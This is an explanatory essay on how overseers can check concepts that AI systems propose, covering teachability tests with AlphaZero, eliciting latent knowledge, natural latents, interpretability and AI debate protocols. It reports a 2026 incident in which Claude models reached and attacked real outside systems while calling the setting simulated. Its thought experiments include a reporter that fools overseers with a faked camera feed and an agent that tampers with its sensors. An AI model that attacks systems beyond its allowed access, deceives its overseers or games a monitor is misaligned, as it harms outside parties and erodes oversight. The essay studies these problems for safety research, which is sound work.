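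The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the team assigned puzzles at random. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but think that players at this level are less open to such priming because they routinely search for unusual ideas. A second group of grandmasters could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's lines in random positions. The network students had such a comparison group, but one would be hard to recruit for the human experiment because there are few world champions.

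Even if the players learned the concepts, nobody can yet state them. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but say it isn't clear exactly what the example positions have in common. The players could apply something to new cases without being able to explain it, which is only part of understanding a result.

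Chess also has an advantage over most sciences because every game has a result. AlphaZero's record of winning gives players good reason to treat its move as the right answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI research, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play in Go improved after superhuman programs appeared. That improvement happened without any search for concepts inside a network. Metallurgists who learned to recognise K-alloys as an AI system does would have no game results to show that the skill was worth having.

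### Teaching as a test

In the 1980s the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three increasingly demanding standards for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner must also teach people what it has learned. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) gives the modern version of the ultra-strong standard, in which people who receive the system's explanations must perform measurably better on new cases than people who study the examples by themselves.

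The comparison with self-study matters because people can learn from examples alone. The chess experiment was incomplete in this respect because it had no group that studied the same puzzles without AlphaZero's lines.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues began running trials of this kind in the 2010s. In one, people could not work out a rule about relationships from examples alone, but applied it correctly after reading the definition a program had learned. In a later trial, people who were given a theory too complicated for them to use did worse than people who had studied alone. An accurate explanation from an AI system can therefore make its readers worse at the task.

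*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports a trial on a more general skill, choosing the most informative examples to look at next. One group taught themselves, another read explanations generated with a language model, and a third read short explanations by experts. The generated explanations were not yet enough to teach the strategy. There was also a systematic gap between automated measures of explanation quality and what people learned. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a language model's approval of an explanation instead of testing the people who read it.

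Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a similar test for concepts that exist only inside a model. They treat a machine concept as a function that assigns a value to each case, such as whether a chess position contains concept 23. A person discusses the concept with the model, works through examples and quizzes, and then predicts the value for new cases. The score is how often the predictions match the function's values. If nobody can query the function directly, Kim and colleagues would instead measure a practical result, such as whether the person's chess rating rises.

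A test of whether someone has learned a concept should have equal numbers of cases with and without it. If only five in a hundred positions contain the concept, someone who always answers "no" will score 95% without having learned anything. The test should also include cases where the concept and an easier substitute give different answers. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model whose concept of a good response favours flowery language. A person might learn to pick out long responses instead, and would still do well if the flowery responses in the test were also the long ones.

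The proposal depends on the model being a cooperative teacher. Kim and colleagues warn that conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead its users, and they think other ways of inspecting models may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also point out that models often cannot identify the causes of their own behaviour, so even an honest model may explain its concept badly.

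### New words for machine concepts

The chess study taught through puzzles instead of language, but in most sciences people need a word for a concept to discuss it, write it into a protocol and correct one another's use of it. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people can't understand AI systems with existing vocabulary alone, because a familiar word such as "good" may correspond to a slightly different concept in the model.

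Hewitt and his co-authors proposed adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary, a method that Kim and colleagues call neologism learning. The word might stand for what the model treats as a good answer, as opposed to what people mean by "good". A person can then use the word in a prompt or ask the model about it. Hewitt and his co-authors tested one word that controlled the length of answers and another that made them more varied. People already understood both concepts, so these tests showed that a model can learn a new word but did not show whether people can learn a new concept from it.

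A word also makes it easy to believe that a concept exists. Blondlot's colleagues had a name for N-rays and could talk about them for months, although N-rays do not exist. A model's fluent answers about its new word are weak evidence that the word refers to a real kind of thing, since the models that Yan and colleagues tested wrote just as fluently about sending messages instantly by entanglement, which is impossible.

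### What a pass proves

A radiologist could learn from examples to recognise the class of chest X-rays that all came from one scanner. Her answers on new films might match the AI system's almost perfectly, and she would then pass the test that Kim and colleagues propose. But she would have learned to recognise a scanner, and if she used the class to predict who would die early, her predictions would go wrong as soon as the hospital moved its sickest patients to another machine.

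Teaching tests measure people's agreement with the AI system. That agreement is useful when the system is right, as AlphaZero usually is about chess. When nobody knows whether the system is right, researchers also need an independent measurement, such as the outcomes of patients X-rayed on a different scanner.

Whether passing a test of teachability is evidence for a concept depends on how often spurious concepts also pass. If an overseer thinks a concept is equally likely to be sound or spurious, and 60% of each kind are teachable, a pass should leave the overseer's confidence at 50%. Spurious concepts may be easier to teach, because a scanner leaves a simpler mark on a film than a disease does. If 60% of spurious concepts pass and only 40% of sound ones do, a pass should lower the overseer's confidence from 50% to 40%. None of these experiments measured the two rates, which would require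 mixing concepts known to be spurious with sound ones and teaching both in the same way.

Learning the concept is still useful because the overseer can then test it in new ways. A metallurgist who has learned to classify K-alloys can pick her own samples, including ones the AI system has never seen, and check whether they resist fatigue. If several people learn the concept separately and then classify new samples alike, its rules are probably coherent. That is some progress, but people can also agree on how to apply a concept that has no scientific value, as astrologers do with star signs.

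A failure to learn a concept is harder to interpret than a success. The grandmasters made no progress on three concepts and did worse on two, but with only four puzzles per concept, these results may mean very little. The examples may have been poor, the time too short, or the concepts beyond what people can learn. Schut and colleagues also excluded most candidate concepts before any human saw them, because their method could not show that a network student would learn them. Some of those candidates may describe real features of chess that help AlphaZero win. An overseer who accepted only teachable concepts would miss them, but would have to judge them by their results alone in order to accept them.

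## Finding human concepts in an AI's model of the world

If people cannot learn some of an AI system's concepts, they can let the system keep its own concepts and try to find whatever corresponds to human ones in its model of the world. AI safety researchers call this problem ontology identification. They first encountered it as a question about goals, because programmers define a goal using the concepts of their day, which the system may later replace with better ones.

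### A goal written in atoms

The usual thought experiment involves an agent built to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks easy to define, since in diamond each carbon atom bonds to four others. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The agent's score is the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

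Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic objects of type 6. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep making diamonds. The agent's goal doesn't include this reinterpretation, so if read literally, it gives every outcome in the new model a score of zero. The agent may still assign a tiny probability to a universe of basic atoms, perhaps one in which a giant computer simulates nuclear physics and feeds the agent its data. Only events in that universe would affect the score, so the agent would choose its actions for their effects there.

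Rewriting the goal also requires decisions that the programmers never made. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a definition written before nuclear physics doesn't settle whether it counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them in a model that contains only particles.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this sort of event an ontological crisis. A programmer can avoid one by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which remain the same sort of thing whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc rejected this approach because people care about the world, not the readings, and an agent might get good readings by tampering with the sensors.

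He proposed a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U is the old scoring rule, a new state s gets the score U(φ(s)). To choose φ, a program looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. If the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same result as predicting the effect in the new model. The sensor readings should match too.

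In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The program mapped each new end to the matching old end, the new second cell to the old second and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. Only the new right-hand end gets the full score, which is surely what the programmers would want.

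De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A later report on AI oversight pointed out a more basic flaw. Suppose the new model includes a cell where a painted screen looks to the agent like the right-hand end. If everything the agent sees and does there matches what would happen at the real end, the best map matches the painted cell to the right-hand end, and the agent gets the full score without reaching the real one.

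### The vault and its camera

That report is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), and most of it concerns a similar deception. It describes an AI system that operates a vault containing a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. The system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage people would approve of.

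Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and hang a photograph of it in front of the camera. Both produce footage of a diamond. But if the predictor correctly forecasts the second plan's footage because of the photograph, its calculations must contain information about the photograph. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions using that information.

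"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" analyses a simplified case in which the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

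A direct translator converts values in the predictor's network into values in the human's network. It finds the points where there is diamond and looks up which human description covers them. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage. When a photograph hides the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

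Trainers can use only questions whose answers they know. On these questions, a person who watches the footage reaches the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Adding more of these questions does not separate the two reporters, just as examining more emeralds before 2030 cannot distinguish "green" from "grue". If the trainers mislabel even one case, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake.

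### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues treat research as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another looks for a case where it fails. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other viewers and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get some of these cases wrong, but it could match the operator's labels by simulating the best conclusion that anyone could reach using human concepts.

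Another approach is to use AI assistance, including debate between AI systems, to improve people's understanding before they label anything. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person. This approach would still fail when the predictor relied on a physical principle that human science had not discovered even with AI assistance.

People could also adopt whatever model makes the best predictions, even if a machine found it. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People would then have excellent predictions of the footage and still have to work out which parts of the model correspond to a diamond, which is the original problem.

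Other proposals penalise features of the reporter itself, such as complexity. A complexity penalty should favour a direct translator, which needs only a dictionary between the two networks, over a human simulator, which needs the whole human model. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor's network while the human model stays the same size, in which case the simulator would be simpler once the predictor is large enough.

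Consistency checks look more promising. If two break-ins are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a viewer. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could learn to pass such checks too, but they considered the question open.

None of their 2021 proposals survived every counterexample, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. They rejected a method if it had even one plausible failure. The results show that nobody had a method guaranteed to work, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. For practical use, they suggested training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

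### A turbine blade with an extra variable

The vault example involves only familiar things. To see what happens with a new concept, suppose an airline uses an AI system to decide which turbine blades to replace. The inspectors' model has three variables: whether a blade is cracked, whether a scan on the ground shows a line, and whether the blade breaks in flight. A crack can cause both the line and the break.

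The AI system's model has no variable for cracks. It records the gaps between grains of metal throughout the blade, and a property, K, that metallurgists have no concept for. In a blade with K, gaps that open in flight close as the engine cools, so the scan doesn't detect them. A direct translator needs a rule for when a blade counts as "cracked", such as when the gaps join up over at least two millimetres while the engine is hot.

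| Blade | Predicted scan | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sound | Clean | Not cracked | Not cracked |
| Ordinary, cracked | Line | Cracked | Cracked |
| K, cracked | Clean | Cracked | Not cracked |

If the training set contains only ordinary blades, the two reporters get identical scores. On the cracked K-blade, only the direct translator gives the answer that would keep the aircraft on the ground, and it can do so even if the inspectors have never heard of K.

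An inspector might ask why the scan missed the crack. Inspectors are familiar with gaps and cooling, so the translator can answer that the gaps closed as the engine cooled. If the inspector then asks why the gaps close in this blade but not in others, the answer is K, and the inspectors' model has no variable for K. The translator could report that variable 803 has the value 1, but the inspectors wouldn't know what that variable stands for. The translator also couldn't be used to explain, in the inspectors' terms, whether K is one property or several.

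The inspectors can still start from the familiar answers. They can ask which of their 400 blades have cracks that the scanner misses, cut those blades open and look for what they have in common.

All this assumes that the system's model contains information about the gaps. If trainers had scored the system only on predicting scans, and every K-blade scanned clean, the system could predict a clean scan from K alone and would not need to track cracks. A direct translator would then have nothing to translate. In the example, the system must also predict which blades break, so the gaps matter to its score. Christiano and colleagues judge whether a system "knows" a fact in much the same way, by looking at whether the fact makes a difference to how well the system does in training.

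### Whether familiar answers are enough for safety

Christiano and colleagues call their aim narrow elicitation. They want the system to correctly answer questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, but they do not ask it to explain new concepts. They think there is a good chance this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

They argue that people need an AI system only to keep them alive, healthy and free to think while they work out for themselves what a good future would be. These conditions are familiar. If a plan leaves it unclear whether people still count as alive or healthy, it has already gone wrong, and overseers can reject it without settling the question. Footage of contented people might come from a working camera, a moving picture or hired actors, and overseers can ask about each possibility in ordinary words.

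Narrow elicitation could work even when the overseers' science is false. Suppose an AI system's model represents viruses as the cause of influenza, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch influenza at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner had picked out the ten guests and made them ill, the system should answer that miasma was absent. The overseers would learn about the poisoner but still believe in bad air. They could also ask how many nurses would fall ill if the nurses washed their hands, and act on the answer without understanding the reason for it.

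Someone has to think of that question, though. In 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. A direct translator would have confirmed both properties. It could also have answered whether the chemicals would lead to skin cancer decades later, but nobody had any reason to ask how a refrigerator might affect sunlight. Chemists worked out in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer. People often learn from a new concept which familiar questions they should be asking.

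Christiano and colleagues raise another difficulty themselves. In their example, a very capable system designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years later its viewers decide to devote their lives to making paperclips, without noticing anything wrong at any stage. Narrow elicitation cannot distinguish chance influences from a plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

One suggestion is to compare the viewers with what they would have become after seeing other, equally harmless-looking advertisements. If nearly all those versions would have found the paperclip plan absurd, the actual outcome is suspect. But this comparison can mislead, because people stay sane in only a narrow range of atmospheres. If the system compared many different atmospheres, madness would look like the normal result, and the overseers would need some further reason to prefer the air that people are used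 to. The method also requires the system to predict outcomes in many hypothetical cases, which may go beyond reporting what its model already contains.

The case for narrow elicitation seems strongest for rejecting plans whose harm would be visible soon, and much weaker for deciding whether to adopt a new concept, because a direct translator reports what is in the system's model, including its mistakes. If K is spurious, the translator will report cracks that do not exist, and inspectors who know nothing about K will have to cut blades open to learn whether the cracks are real.

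### Why two minds might share a concept

Direct translation assumes that some function connects the AI system's variables to human ones. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say precisely what this function should do, or why it should exist. A possible reason for it to exist is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds will converge on many of the same abstractions because those abstractions are useful summaries of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a critic of the hypothesis, attributes it to the AI safety researcher John Wentworth.

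Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. A latent variable is one that an agent infers instead of observing. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables to explain them. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

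- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observable is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one portion from those in the other.

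If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any latent variable Bob could use that also satisfies mediation. This is because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is part of what they have in common, since it can be read from either observable alone. Conversely, Alice has this guarantee only if her variable can be worked out from each of X₁ and X₂, because Bob is allowed to use either one as his latent variable.

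The theorem allows small errors in the two conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first (a fair coin toss has one bit). The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

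In ontology identification, Alice represents the overseers and Bob the AI system. Suppose a human concept such as temperature is a natural latent, and the system makes the same predictions as the overseers using variables that fully explain what the observables have in common. Those variables then determine the temperature, so a direct translation exists, an assurance the 2021 report lacked. The overseers still have to find that translation, and the theorem does not provide a way to recognise a human simulator.

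Natural latents help less with new concepts. If K is a natural latent over the two halves of a blade, K must be recoverable from any human model that makes the same predictions as the AI's and fully explains what the halves share. Metallurgists who have never heard of K probably have no such model. They would find that the halves resemble each other in ways they can't explain, so they would at least know where a concept was missing.

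Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist. If a thief puts a photograph in front of the vault's camera, the footage no longer shows where the diamond is. The diamond's location then fails the redundancy condition for any observable the thief has faked, so the guarantee does not hold in the cases where overseers most need it.

The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is also sensitive to small differences. Suppose that Alice is certain two screens will stay blank, while Bob gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that both will show the same random million-bit message. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. But Alice's natural latent carries no information, while Bob's, which is whatever the screens show, carries about 1,000 bits on average. People and an AI system could therefore agree closely on nearly everything and still have very different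 natural latents.

### How much minds converge in practice

Wentworth and Lorell cite several kinds of evidence that minds often converge on similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Researchers find many recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works.

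Researchers disagree about how much networks converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks approach a single shared representation of reality. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later challenge by other researchers, who corrected the similarity measures for network size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence. They still found that networks matched in which items they placed close together. Two networks might both place robins near sparrows but differ in how they relate birds as a group to machines.

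Even strong convergence would have more than one explanation. The essay *An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems converge on the human-scale world as it appears through human instruments and theories. Language models also learn from human writing, so their agreement with people is partly copying, which is weak evidence for a concept. The human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network are better evidence, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. But people designed chess, including its fixed rules and small board.

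Some concepts may depend on the mind that uses them. A reader commenting on *The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 account of his research programme, suggests that love and humour are natural for humans but perhaps not for AI systems. If so, convergence would be most reliable for concepts like temperature, and less reliable for some of the concepts overseers would want to use in judging whether people are flourishing.

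### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that language models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. They imagine an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be tracking something more specific.

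Their most useful point is that researchers can locate a representation without interpreting it. A candidate representation should appear reliably in the same circumstances. Changing it should affect the model's behavior in specific ways, beyond the disruption that a random change of the same size would cause. Descriptions of it in human terms should fail or keep changing while the measurements stay the same. Researchers could then refer to the representation by its coordinates and study it, as astronomers can track an object before they know what it is.

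They also offer a counting argument that such representations are possible. They treat any set of a network's internal states as a property, that of being in one of those states. A network with N possible states then has 2ᴺ properties. With only 300 states, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the number of states is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

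Real networks have finitely many states, so anyone could in principle describe a property by listing which states have it, with one bit per state. Most properties have no description much shorter than that. A network with N states has 2ᴺ possible properties, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than the full list, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have one.

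The same argument would apply to a panel of 300 light switches, which has far more than 300 states and more properties than there are short descriptions, but nobody concludes that the panel has alien concepts. Nearly all the counted properties are as arbitrary as a group made up of Trajan's column and Julius Caesar, and no model uses them. Pierucci and colleagues concede that most are not representations and that experiments must show which ones a model uses, which removes most of the argument's force. A trained network is a finite file, so every property it computes has a finite description: the part of the file that computes it. That description may be far too long for anyone to understand, but the existence of indescribable properties doesn't make this any more likely.

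A better argument in their favour is that most methods start with a human label, such as "refusal" or "deception", and look for something inside the model that matches it. Finding mostly familiar concepts this way reveals little about how many unfamiliar ones the model has.

Methods that start from the model have existed for some time. *Asking without Telling* (2020) let early language models sort linguistic examples into classes of their own. The classes included distinctions that the human annotators had not made, such as one between large and small numbers, but people could easily describe them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, then tries to reconstruct the activity from the sentences alone. The quality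 of the reconstruction shows how much information the sentences preserved. A poor reconstruction might point to a concept that words can't express, but it might also mean that the sentences left out something ordinary.

A 2026 investigation shows why overseers want evidence besides a model's own words. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Anthropic had told several Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems belonging to other organisations. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the setting was simulated, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making it clearer that the setting was real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. All the concepts involved were familiar, so the case is evidence of a gap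 between a model's words and its internal state, not of a xeno-representation.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that safety tests look only for dangers people have already named, such as deception and power-seeking, and could miss an important distinction outside that list. If researchers found a representation that tended to appear before harmful actions, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it appeared, even if nobody could interpret it. Such a monitor would be useful, but overseers would first need to observe enough harmful actions to know which representation to watch. The paper's examples of xeno-representations are also all hypothetical.

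Finding a concept inside a model also doesn't show that the concept describes the world. Suppose engineers find the pattern of activity that stands for K in the airline's system. When they increase it, the system predicts that more cracks will close as the engine cools. This shows that the system uses K to make predictions. A hospital's AI system might use the class of X-rays from one scanner to make predictions, and that class would pass the same test. To find out whether K exists in the blades, the engineers would have to change the metal and see whether the cracks still close.

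## Debate and related methods when the judge lacks the concept

Engineers can cut open a few blades to find out whether K exists, but they can't cut open every blade for every category an AI system proposes. Researchers in scalable oversight have therefore looked for ways to have AI systems find the one place in a long argument where a human check is most useful. The best-known method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

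### From a thousand checks to one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Counting primes shows how this could work. Suppose Alice, one of the agents, claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Checking her claim directly would mean testing about a thousand numbers. Instead, the judge asks Alice for a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether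 it is prime.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can decide a debate about a calculation with s simple logical steps by reading log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. One debater, Alice, writes out every step, and the other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result of that step and its two inputs.

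However, the judge must be able to check the step that remains. A judge who has never heard of prime numbers could follow all ten rounds of additions and still be unable to decide the last one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explicitly assumes that people can judge each step of the computation it uses to model an AI system. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes that every answer will rest on a context "in which the human fully understood why that answer is correct".

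### Unfolding a new term

An AI system might define a new concept in stages. Suppose that an alloy is K₁ if it is banded both with and without a certain heat treatment. It is K₂ if it is K₁ both with and without a second treatment, and so on up to K₂₀. A metallurgist can replace K₂₀ with words she already knows. But each definition uses the previous one twice, so the full replacement is a list of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) claims such as "the alloy is banded after treatments 3, 7 and 12". In general, n such definitions expand into 2ⁿ claims.

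The metallurgist could summarise this list, because the alloy has to be banded after every combination of treatments. A definition that mixed "both", "either" and "only one" might have no short summary.

Debate avoids the list by following one branch. If Alice says that an alloy is K₂₀, it must be K₁₉ both with and without the twentieth treatment, and Bob picks the claim he says is false. After twenty such choices, they disagree only about whether the alloy is banded after one series of treatments. The judge has read twenty short definitions and needs one experiment instead of a million. For more complicated definitions, Alice can say whether each part is true, and Bob can pick the part he thinks she has misreported.

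A judge can sometimes evaluate an argument without having its terms defined. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in category theory over whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these words can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues do not assume that people are good at this, and they ask whether a debater could sneak in a step that only looks logical. The method also needs premises that both sides accept. If Bob denies that an alloy is K, the judge again needs a definition of K.

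Some new concepts have no definition in known terms. A system might introduce K only through laws about it, or K might be a category that a neural network learned from examples. The debate then stops with Alice asserting that an alloy is K and Bob denying it. The judge could look up the network's label for the alloy, but Bob may be disputing that label. Irving and colleagues thought a judge could check the use of an unfamiliar concept when it follows mechanical rules, but they noted that much human reasoning relies on concepts nobody can formalise. The debaters could still argue about what K predicts in known terms, such as which of ten samples will break first, or someone could teach the judge to recognise K before the debate.

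Debate can be good at exposing a spurious concept even when the judge has no definition of it. Suppose Alice defends a concept that picks out a class of chest X-rays whose patients tend to die early. Bob only needs to point out that the X-rays all came from one scanner, which the judge can look up. When a concept is sound, Alice has no comparable fact to offer in its favour. She can point out that Bob has found no flaw in it, but that is good evidence only if Bob would have found a flaw had there been one.

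### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob may be unable to find a flaw even when he knows one exists. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

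*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims it is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows it is not, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take more computing than either debater has. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but not which.

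The same thing could happen with K₂₀. Suppose an alloy is banded after all but one of the 1,048,576 combinations of treatments, and neither debater knows which one is the exception. If Bob has to guess at each of the twenty levels, he will reach the false claim about once in a million debates. In the rest, the laboratory will find that the alloy is banded, just as it would if Alice were right, so the short debate saves work only if Bob knows which combination to test.

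New concepts make this problem worse because restating them in older terms makes arguments longer. An argument that takes an expert one line with the right concept may take hundreds of steps without it, and any of those steps could contain an error. Barnes and Christiano also observed that experts may trust a concept because of long experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. An honest debater who relies on such a concept may have no chain of checkable steps to offer.

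*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an earlier protocol that lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which for K₂₀ would again mean writing out the list of a million claims.

### An opponent who only estimates

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 reply to this problem, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works as follows:

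1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

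In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes rise each round, so Bob cannot gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true but remains certain that one is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats this, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice gains very little, even though Bob never found the false subclaim.

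The guarantee is that an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and her way of splitting the problem is stable. Here d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. If Alice is dishonest, Bob always has a strategy that limits her average score to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computation than Alice to do this, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only when each claim splits into a few parts.

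An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims have only a small effect on its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version is from July 2026.

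The staged definition of K₂₀ does badly by this measure. An alloy loses its K₂₀ status if either half of the definition fails, so ρ is 2 at every level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With twenty levels, that is about a million debates, which is no better than letting Bob guess.

Suppose instead that each stage requires any two of three tests, and that the alloy passes all three every time. A stage would then fail only if two answers changed, which lowers ρ to 1.5. Training would need on the order of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, debates, although the full definition expands into about 3.5 billion parts. Overseers therefore have a reason to prefer concepts that rest on several overlapping tests. Boyd's property clusters are an example, since a robin without the usual plumage is still a robin.

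The protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice cannot find a stable way to split it, so it may also reject a sound concept that depends on a long chain of exact conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest. That would help with a mathematical concept, but not with a physical category that has no definition in known terms, because no person could judge the final claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

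### Critiques and decomposition

A simpler method is to have one AI system critique another's answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and then scores the answer. A critique is useful if it describes a flaw that the judge can recognise. For example, a metallurgist could easily check the objection that all forty samples of K came from the same furnace. She could not evaluate the objection that sample 12 is K₁₈ only when quenched unless the critic and the first system went on to argue about what that means, which would make the exchange a debate.

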